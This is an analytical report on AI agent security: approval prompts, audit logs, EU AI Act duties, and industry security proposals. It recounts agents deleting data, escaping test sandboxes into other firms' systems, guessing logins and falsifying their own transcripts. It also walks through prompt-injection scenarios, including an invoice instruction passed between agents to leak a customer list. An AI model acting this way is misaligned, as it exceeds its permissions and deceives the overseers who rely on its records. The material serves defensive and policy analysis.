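Now suppose only one action in 1,000 was irreversible and people had to approve only those. Reviewing the remaining 20,000 prompts at two minutes each would take about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks, spread across all users. On average, a user would see one prompt for every 50 tasks, which is rare enough that it might still get their attention.

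This is why developers usually make an exception for irreversible actions. Díaz and colleagues want explicit confirmation for large financial transactions, large deletions, and changes to security settings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its classifier did much better than the testers.

Asking less often will not be enough, because the testers missed many dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. The remaining prompts also need to make the consequences clear. Plans may do this better than single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of requests to take a particular action. Some were probably objecting to a design choice and not to a danger, but they were reading the plans. Google's tutorial for Antigravity shows that it can also present a plan and wait for the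 user to click "Proceed".

A company also has to recognise irreversible actions in advance, which can be hard. For example, the Codex agent that deleted users' home directories was trying to set up a temporary folder. Irreversible actions can also be frequent. An agent that answers customers' emails takes one every time it sends a reply. Companies can make more actions reversible, for instance by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a holding area. People could then concentrate on the payments, deletions and security changes that nobody can undo.

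### Who answers for an automated approval

Some people will object that automated approval weakens accountability. When a manager approves a payment, the company knows whom to ask if the money goes missing. If a classifier allows the payment, the user can say they never saw it, the administrator can say they only switched the feature on, and the developer can say it never promised to catch everything. Díaz and colleagues base accountability on human controllers, partly so that agents can't act in critical situations without clear human oversight.

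On a help page, Google tells Chrome users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It also warns there that the agent might complete a purchase without the user's permission. Users could therefore be responsible for a purchase they had no chance to approve.

Critics reply that a routine click doesn't provide much accountability either. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that Anthropic's approval figures show the person in the loop is no longer a meaningful safeguard. If someone has accepted 200 prompts in a day, their name on the 201st shows that they clicked, but not that they made a decision. The approval may even protect the developer by shifting blame to a user who had little idea what the command would do.

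An automated check can at least leave a better record. Anthropic says that every tool call on its developer platform includes the outcome of its permission check. An investigator could use this to find out whether the check missed a danger or a company's settings allowed the action. Responsibility would then fall on whoever wrote the rules or chose the settings, who had more time to think than a user in the middle of a task.

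The record can still show an action as authorised when nobody at the company using the agent authorised it. Anthropic's check treats messages sent through the user's channel as evidence of what the user wants. If a company passes its customers' messages through that channel, a customer's request can cause the check to allow an action it would otherwise block. Anthropic advises companies to require human approval for any tool they would not let a customer run without review.

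The reply is convincing for routine actions, where individual approval was mostly a formality, but less so when a mistake would affect someone who never agreed to the risk. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes roughly this distinction. He uses auto mode for all his own code, but goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf.

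## Audit trails and what the law requires of them

After a mistaken deletion, the user may remember clicking "approve" but not what the prompt showed, and the agent's account may be wrong. An audit trail should let an investigator work out what happened without relying on either of them.

### What a useful record contains

Díaz and colleagues want developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, its outputs and, ideally, its reasoning between steps. The parameters matter because a call to the "delete" tool could empty the trash or erase the only backup. The logged inputs have to include every document the agent read as well as the user's request, since a planted instruction arrives in a document.

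Suppose the storage agent from the earlier examples deletes the only copy of an old backup. A record of the deletion might contain the following invented details.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 4 March, 14:02:07, session 8812, step 31 | When did the file disappear, and what happened just before? |
| Agent and version | storage-agent-04, with model and software versions | Which other agents might make the same mistake? |
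| Acting for | Finance manager | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Instruction | "Clear out the old files on the shared drive" | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Inputs read | List of the archive folder; supplier-notes.docx | Could something the agent read have redirected it? |
| Reasoning | "Not opened for 14 months, probably a duplicate" | Did the agent misunderstand or overstep? |
| Tool and parameters | delete_file, /archive/backup-2023.zip, permanent | What exactly did the agent do? |
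| Type of action | Changes data, irreversible | Should a safeguard have stepped in? |
| Permission check | Allowed by the rule "clean-up tasks may delete files"; no prompt shown | Who or what let it through? |
| Result | Succeeded, 41 GB removed | Did the deletion take effect? |
| Report to user | "Removed one duplicate file" | Did the user get a true account? |

The entries suggest that the agent mistook the backup for a duplicate, although the folder list it had just read contained no other copy. If the supplier's notes had included an instruction for AI systems to clear the archive, the company would suspect prompt injection and look for other agents that had opened the same document. In either case, the company can narrow the deletion rule that afternoon.

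A session may contain hundreds of such records. Some problems, such as the agents' coordination at Hugging Face, appear only when someone compares sessions. Díaz and colleagues recommend a secure, central logging system, which makes sessions easier to compare and lets a company search for every action by one model version.

The software that runs the agent's tools should write the record, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out. But if the agent writes a program called "cleanup" and runs it, the tool log may contain only one line for a thousand deletions. In that case, the company also needs a copy of the program and the computer's own record of changed files.

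### Agent identity and protection from alteration

If the storage agent uses the finance manager's login, the file system will record that the manager deleted the backup. Díaz and colleagues want agents to have verifiable identities of their own, so that a log can separate what a person did from what an agent did for them. The log needs both names, because the company might blame the manager if the agent's name is missing and can't tell whether the agent had authority to act if the manager's is. When one agent hands work to another, the log should also record each handoff back to the person who made the original request.

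Keeping the log where the agent can't write to it prevents the simplest kind of tampering. A company can make other changes detectable by linking the records with fingerprints, short codes that a standard function calculates from a piece of data. The system calculates each record's fingerprint from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number *i*, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone alters record 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder with full access could recalculate the whole chain, or cut off the last ten records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The company can catch both by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to a separate system that the intruder can't reach.

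This method protects a record only after the system has written it. A false entry gets a valid fingerprint, so the chain would not have exposed the agents in the Hugging Face attack that falsified their transcripts as they went along. A company can look for such falsification by comparing the agent's account with an independent record, such as the file system's.

### Retention and the privacy cost

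A complete log also copies much of what the agent has read. If the storage agent opens the payroll, the salaries end up in the log, where people without access to the payroll may be able to read them. The log can also collect passwords, medical letters and a record of each employee's requests during the day. Díaz and colleagues therefore say that developers must protect sensitive data inside the logs.

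A company can mask passwords before storing a record and limit who may search the log. It can also store a document's name and fingerprint instead of its text. The fingerprint shows which version the agent read, but an investigator can't recover the text from it. If an attacker has since removed a line they planted in the document, or the agent has deleted the document, the investigator can no longer see what the agent read.

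A sensible compromise might be to keep documents and reasoning for some months and the list of actions for years. The company would be less able to explain old incidents but could still establish what an agent had deleted. For agents with access to valuable systems, such as an AI developer's training data, it may be worth keeping everything longer and paying for tighter security around the log.

### Keeping a log and monitoring one

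Logging preserves evidence, while monitoring means a person or system examines it and can respond. A company can log well but barely monitor. For example, Anthropic had the transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before it searched them.

Companies tend to neglect monitoring because logs are cheap to store but slow to review. Suppose agents complete a million tasks with 20 actions each, and the record of each action, without the documents, takes up five kilobytes. The whole log would be about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but one person reading full-time at 30 seconds a record would need roughly 90 years to finish it. Automated monitors therefore have to do most of the reading, so the log has to be in a form they can use.

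In June 2025, Chuvakin listed both logging and detection among the controls in Agentspace, then Google Cloud's platform for business agents, along with authentication and checks on security settings. His account does not cover which fields the platform records or how long it keeps them. A customer would need to find out whether the log includes documents the agent only read, because without those it would be hard to investigate a prompt injection or a leak.

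### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. Under *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use.

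Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's draft compliance notes, lists these fields as if they applied to every high-risk system. The fields would also be a poor template for an agent's logs because they include neither tool calls nor parameters.

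For other systems, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, suggests that logging each model run can serve all three purposes, and that records of training data and software versions can help trace a fault to its source. This suits a model that scores loan applications one at a time. An agent's mistake may develop over 30 steps, so its log also has to show how the steps connect.

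*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that even logs with tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody properly exercised. In the storage example, "approved by the finance manager" would not show whether the prompt named the backup or only displayed a command. Recording the prompt's text and how long the manager took to answer would help. The paper's legal conclusion is debatable, because Article 12 mentions none of this. But Article 12 does require records relevant to identifying risks, and careless approval is one of those risks, given the evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing.

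Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. An "approve" button that appears 200 times a day would probably not satisfy these requirements by itself.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The main duties for a high-risk agent are as follows.

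| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Use the system according to its instructions (Article 26) |
| Keeping logs | At least six months, for logs it controls (Article 19) | At least six months, for logs it controls (Article 26) |
| Oversight | Make effective oversight possible (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people with authority to act (Article 26) |
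| Monitoring | Follow the system's performance on the market (Article 72) | Monitor its operation and report risks to the provider (Article 26) |

When a provider hosts an agent for a customer, each may hold only part of the log, which may not be enough to explain an incident. Their contract should therefore specify which records each party keeps and how quickly they will share them.

Six months is also fairly short. Anthropic found the earliest of its hacking-test incidents about seven months after it happened. The six-month rule did not apply to those tests, but a company that deleted its transcripts as soon as the rule allowed could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it. EU data protection law also limits how long a company can keep personal data in the logs in case it is needed later.

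### Which agents the duties cover and when

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as with some medical devices. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

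Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends for it. An agent sold to rank job applicants would be high-risk, whereas one sold to tidy files normally would not, regardless of how much it could delete. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of the intended purpose. If a manager ignores the provider's instructions and uses a general office agent to rank applicants, the provider has not necessarily sold a high-risk system. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties.

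The draft guidelines treat connected systems as one if their outputs influence decisions. If the storage agent collected CVs and passed them to a ranking system, the whole arrangement could be high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not remove the classification, so a company can't avoid it by having a person approve the ranking.

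The classification leaves out many of the agents that caused trouble in 2026. Coding agents like the one that erased PocketOS's database are not listed as such, and neither are agents that do AI research inside a laboratory. DeepMind's roadmap is mainly about such internal agents. A developer may have excellent reasons to log what they do, but Article 12 will generally not require it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is fair, since Article 12 leaves so much detail open, but until the duties apply, companies' logging will depend on their own judgment and on other laws.

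If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The same rule covers later copies of the unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It's unclear how this will work for agents, whose providers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Replacing the model can change an agent's behaviour more than any redesign of the software around it, so there is a good argument for treating it as a significant change.

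The amending regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a new list of technology codes for the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The code helps establish which organisations are competent to assess an agent, but it does not make agents high-risk.

### Whether internal testing is exempt

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models such as Gemini, Claude and GPT. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce their models' risks. The break-ins in summer 2026 raised the question of whether these duties cover a developer's own tests.

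In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly among the recipients. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

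The doubts come from two exemptions. Article 2(6), quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's powers point out that both companies' incidents happened during testing.

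Article 2(6) looks like a weak defence for a commercial developer, because a model that the company intends to sell does not have research as its sole purpose. Article 2(8) is a better defence, at least for unreleased models, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. It helps less with a model that customers can already use, and it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A developer could answer that it meant to run a closed simulation and that the internet connection was an accident. That would make the exemption depend on the developer's intentions, even though the harm comes from the connection.

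The Commission may be able to act on the incidents without regulating the test itself. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a developer with a powerful model on the European market already has a duty to assess its risks, and an escape during a test is evidence that the developer assessed them poorly. The argument is stronger if the escaped model was already on the market. If it was an unreleased successor, the developer can reply that its duties for that model had not yet begun.

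Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act may cover them because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union", and because it can also apply when a system's output is used there. However, a model that does AI research might fall under the scientific exemption, although "scientific" may not describe work whose purpose is a better commercial product. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) gives researchers a similar warning.

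The broader reading seems better suited to the risk, because companies often use models internally before release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A law that applied only from release would miss the period in which an agent can reach training data and monitoring code. But a sensible purpose doesn't determine what the text means, and developers are entitled to know their duties in advance. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

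On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, and fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Google could face the same legal question. Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test after finding information online and guessing login details. Any such investigation would depend heavily on the developers' own logs, since few outsiders saw what the agents did.

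### What a log can prove

A protected log is good evidence of what an agent did. It can also establish that the agent did not do something, such as open the customer list, provided every route to the list passes through the logging system. After a leak, that evidence could spare a company from warning thousands of customers unnecessarily.

The agent's written reasoning is much weaker evidence of why it acted. An honest but careless agent would write "Probably a duplicate", but a deceptive agent might write the same thing to make a deletion look careless. The written reasoning may also leave out what drove the decision.

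Investigators can learn more from patterns. An agent that deletes many kinds of old files is probably overeager, but one that mainly deletes evidence of its own mistakes needs a different explanation. Investigators can also rebuild the situation from the log and rerun it with one element changed, as DeepMind's researchers did with the budget spreadsheet. If the storage agent doesn't delete the backup when the supplier's notes are removed, the notes probably caused the original deletion. Such a rerun is possible only if the company kept the full text of what the agent read, which is the most privacy-sensitive part of the log.

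The value of an audit trail also depends on when somebody reads it. Even a perfect log could not have restored PocketOS's database, but the company could have learned from it which permission to withdraw before another agent used that permission.

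## Proposals for security standards across companies

A company can read its own agents' logs and withdraw their permissions, but it can't do this for a supplier's or customer's agents. When agents from different companies pass each other work, their safety depends partly on practices the companies share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed such practices in a brief on 3 June 2026. DeepMind published its own proposal on 18 June in *Three Layers of Agent Security*, its paper for policymakers.

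### DeepMind's three layers

Shah and Flynn summarise the paper in one paragraph of their announcement, which describes three layers. The first is the security of individual agents, the second is the security of systems in which many agents interact, and the third is the wider ecosystem, where DeepMind wants to help cyber defenders and make society more resilient. An online commentary, *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* (2026), describes the paper at more length.

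By that account, the advice on individual agents is mostly familiar. Companies should give agents revocable credentials, follow a checklist for secure development, and have a second AI model review an agent's reasoning. Google already does some of this.

In *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, Heaven reports that Shah thinks agents that work without human oversight and take instructions from other agents create a new class of risk.

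Suppose a company divides its office work among three agents. The first reads suppliers' invoices but can't open customer records or send email. The second manages the customer records and takes requests only from the company's other agents. The third emails outside addresses but can send only what the other two give it. An invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address "for reconciliation". The first agent mistakes the instruction for part of the paperwork and passes it on. The second supplies the list because the request came from an agent it trusts, and the third sends it. None of the agents has exceeded its permissions, and a monitor that read only one transcript would probably see a routine handoff.

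If the company runs all three agents, it can mark everything that comes from the invoice as untrusted and keep the mark through each handoff, much as CaMeL does within a single agent. This is far harder if the agents belong to three companies, because each would have to preserve and respect the others' marks, which a shared standard could require.

DeepMind researchers had already proposed something similar. According to TechInformed's *Google DeepMind proposes intelligent delegation for enterprise AI agents*, they want an agent to pass on limited authority, responsibility and a means of monitoring along with any task it delegates. The invoice agent's request would then carry only the authority to process invoices, so the second agent would have grounds to refuse it.

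The commentary *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* lists three group failures from DeepMind's paper. Many agents may compete for the same resource and overwhelm it. An attacker may split a malicious instruction into harmless-looking fragments that agents later reassemble. Or a false signal may spread through agents that react to one another, which DeepMind's paper compares to the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market. In such a crash, each agent might sensibly sell as the price falls, pushing it down further. Tighter permissions wouldn't help, because every agent is allowed to sell. The commentary suggests circuit breakers, which stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast.

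The commentary also points out that the paper's wording changes from "should" and "must" for individual agents to "could" and "may" for groups. This fits *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published a week earlier, in which Google DeepMind and its partners offered researchers up to $10 million and acknowledged that the field lacks tools to predict, measure and monitor how large groups of agents behave. Most safety evaluations still test models in isolation. The second layer is therefore closer to a research agenda than to a standard.

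SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, shares DeepMind's concern that agents could develop unintended properties when they interact at scale.

The break-in at Hugging Face a month later supported the case for the third layer. Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's sandbox, but its own AI-based defences helped it catch the intruders. Defensive agents also create a risk, however. In a SIPRI scenario, an attacking agent learns to attack more aggressively while a defending agent learns to strike back, and without human oversight the two escalate until they do real damage.

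### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is mainly about attacks by outsiders. Besides prompt injection, it covers memory poisoning, the gradual corruption of what an agent remembers, which Díaz and colleagues had also warned about. It adds tool supply chain compromise, in which an attacker takes over a tool the agent relies on and can then use it to run harmful code and feed the agent planted instructions.

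The Forum adds that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats, and that the same safeguards may limit accidents. It calls any consequential action outside an agent's intended scope "misaligned", even if a prompt injection caused it. DeepMind's definition covers only actions whose cause lies in the model or its training, so a leak caused by a prompt injection could count as misaligned for the Forum but not for DeepMind.

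The most usable rule the Forum reports in its brief is a proposal to forbid any one agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it out. The Forum thinks the ban may suit higher-risk uses.

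It is a good rule for a single agent. However, the three office agents above each have only one of the three properties, so they all comply with it, yet together they still leak the customer list. The Forum recognises that malicious inputs can spread from agent to agent, but the rule would have to apply to the whole group to prevent this.

The two organisations agree most closely on permissions. Both favour giving an agent only the access it needs, and Flynn has proposed ending that access when the task is done. The Forum calls this promising but treats it as an open research question, because it makes agents less useful for recurring work. An agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day would need to be given access again each day.

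DeepMind and the Forum differ more on monitoring. Shah and Flynn call it the "backbone" of AI control, and DeepMind monitors agents because they may themselves be misaligned. The Forum mostly discusses detecting attacks, for example by checking an agent's reasoning for signs of prompt injection. It advises companies not to rely on detection alone and to set fixed limits that the agent can't argue its way past. DeepMind would probably agree, since its own plan starts with sandboxes. But a company that followed only the Forum's brief might build a monitor that recognises planted instructions but misses an agent that sabotages its work unprompted.

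The Forum also points out that closer monitoring exposes more of what users do, a drawback that DeepMind's announcement does not mention. The Forum has no solution yet and lists privacy-preserving monitoring as a subject for research.

The brief is weakest on logging. The Forum suggests that companies deploying agents keep audit logs "where appropriate", and describes records of an agent's inputs, rationale and approvals as "a possible future state". Díaz and colleagues had asked for similar records at Google a year earlier, in a paper the brief cites on permissions. Investigators relied on transcripts to reconstruct the summer's incidents, so the recommendation seems too tentative.

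The Forum recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it worries that some approval prompts create an "illusion of oversight" because users click through them. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, published two months later, supported this concern. Checking each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel, and the Forum expects that people may instead step in only when a monitor escalates something, as they already do in DeepMind's prototype for coding agents. Human oversight would then depend heavily on how much the monitor catches.

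### The narrow window

DeepMind argues for acting soon because there is a "narrow window" before multi-agent systems spread, The Decoder reported. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has also called for action in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The two windows could close at quite different times, because agents can spread widely without being that capable.

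The history of email gives the claim some support. Its designers included no reliable way to verify a sender, and companies have spent decades adding checks because too many people use email for it to be replaced. Agents could have the same problem if companies connect millions of them before agreeing on how an agent proves whom it works for.

But DeepMind does not say when the window will close or how anyone could tell that it had, so the claim is hard to test. Moving early could also lead companies to standardise the wrong thing. DeepMind and its partners expected to choose the researchers for their $10 million programme only in autumn 2026, and if the window is as narrow as DeepMind suggests, companies will settle the protocols before that research produces results. It would make sense to agree now on how agents identify themselves and record handoffs, which companies need in any case,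 and to wait to standardise defences against flash crashes until somebody has tested them.

The Hugging Face attack, which happened within weeks of DeepMind's paper, showed that groups of agents can already cause trouble. It is weaker evidence for a standard across companies, because OpenAI ran all of those agents and could have isolated and monitored them itself.

Remarks by a senior staff research scientist at DeepMind that June seemed to go further. *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (Montti, 2026), published on 24 June, summarises the scientist as saying that any system at scale will naturally fail. The headline is stronger than that summary, but both are paraphrases, so neither establishes that the scientist called deployment "unsafe". The remarks may come from "When millions of AI agents meet", an episode of DeepMind's podcast that moon.fm (2026)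 lists as released on 23 June.

The milder claim is almost obviously true. If one task in a million goes badly wrong and agents carry out ten million tasks a day, there will be about ten bad failures daily. Power grids also have regular faults, but companies run them anyway because engineers have learned to keep a local fault from spreading. DeepMind admits that the tools to do this for agents are missing. That is in tension with Shah and Flynn's stated intention to "confidently deploy capable AI today". Someone could be confident about a single well-guarded agent while doubting the safety of millions of interacting ones, but the announcement does not draw that distinction.

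### Voluntary standards and enforceable rules

Neither proposal is binding, and the companies behind both sell agents. Shah and Flynn open their announcement by estimating that agents could create $2.9 trillion in economic value in the United States by 2030. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice bad, since a company whose agents leak data will lose customers. But it may help explain why the Forum sets no minimum for monitoring, no period for keeping logs and no requirement that an outsider check any of it.

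The Forum also divides responsibility among developers, deployers, toolmakers, the websites that agents visit, and users. This division is partly fair, because a user who grants an agent full access increases the damage it can do. But the division also makes it easier for a developer to argue that someone else was at fault, as Google already does on its help page for Chrome.

There is also no single standard to follow. Tech Jack Solutions' *Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap* (2026) counts DeepMind's publications as the fourth framework for agent security in four days, after others from Databricks, Beyond Identity and Hugging Face. A year earlier, Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) tried to bring together expertise that was already fragmented. With so many frameworks, a company can choose the one it finds easiest to meet.

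Still, there is a good case that voluntary practice makes later regulation easier. Regulators need to know what to require, and developers have most of the experience. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because technical standards were not ready. It would have had a weaker excuse if companies had already agreed on what an agent's log should contain. Tech Jack Solutions expects these frameworks to go from "recommended" to "expected" if official guidance refers to them. A court might also hold a careless company to advice that its own industry body had published.

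One could argue that voluntary standards delay rules. If governments wait for standards before regulating, and the companies that would have to obey them do much of the writing, those companies gain time by writing slowly or vaguely. They can also cite their voluntary work as a reason why no law is needed. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner governments regulate, the better.

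The events of the summer favour this second case. On 3 June the Forum listed sandboxes and network restrictions among the core controls for agents. Yet agents from two of its founders broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI's through a flawed sandbox and Anthropic's from tests that were supposed to be offline. Both companies knew the advice, but nobody had the authority to check, before the tests began, that they had followed it.

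Shah seems somewhat sympathetic to this view. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he argued that people worried about AI safety should stop seeking commitments from companies and work on expert oversight and faster governance. He thought the harder problem was getting safety work done within the competing constraints of a frontier company, which a voluntary standard does little to change.

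Whether voluntary standards speed up the law or slow it down depends a good deal on whether governments wait for all three layers. They don't need to wait, because the practices for individual agents are mature enough to require now. An inspector could verify many of these practices, such as giving an agent its own identity, keeping the company's logs out of the agent's reach, and confirming that an "offline" test is offline. Rules for groups of agents will have to wait until researchers can measure what the groups do.
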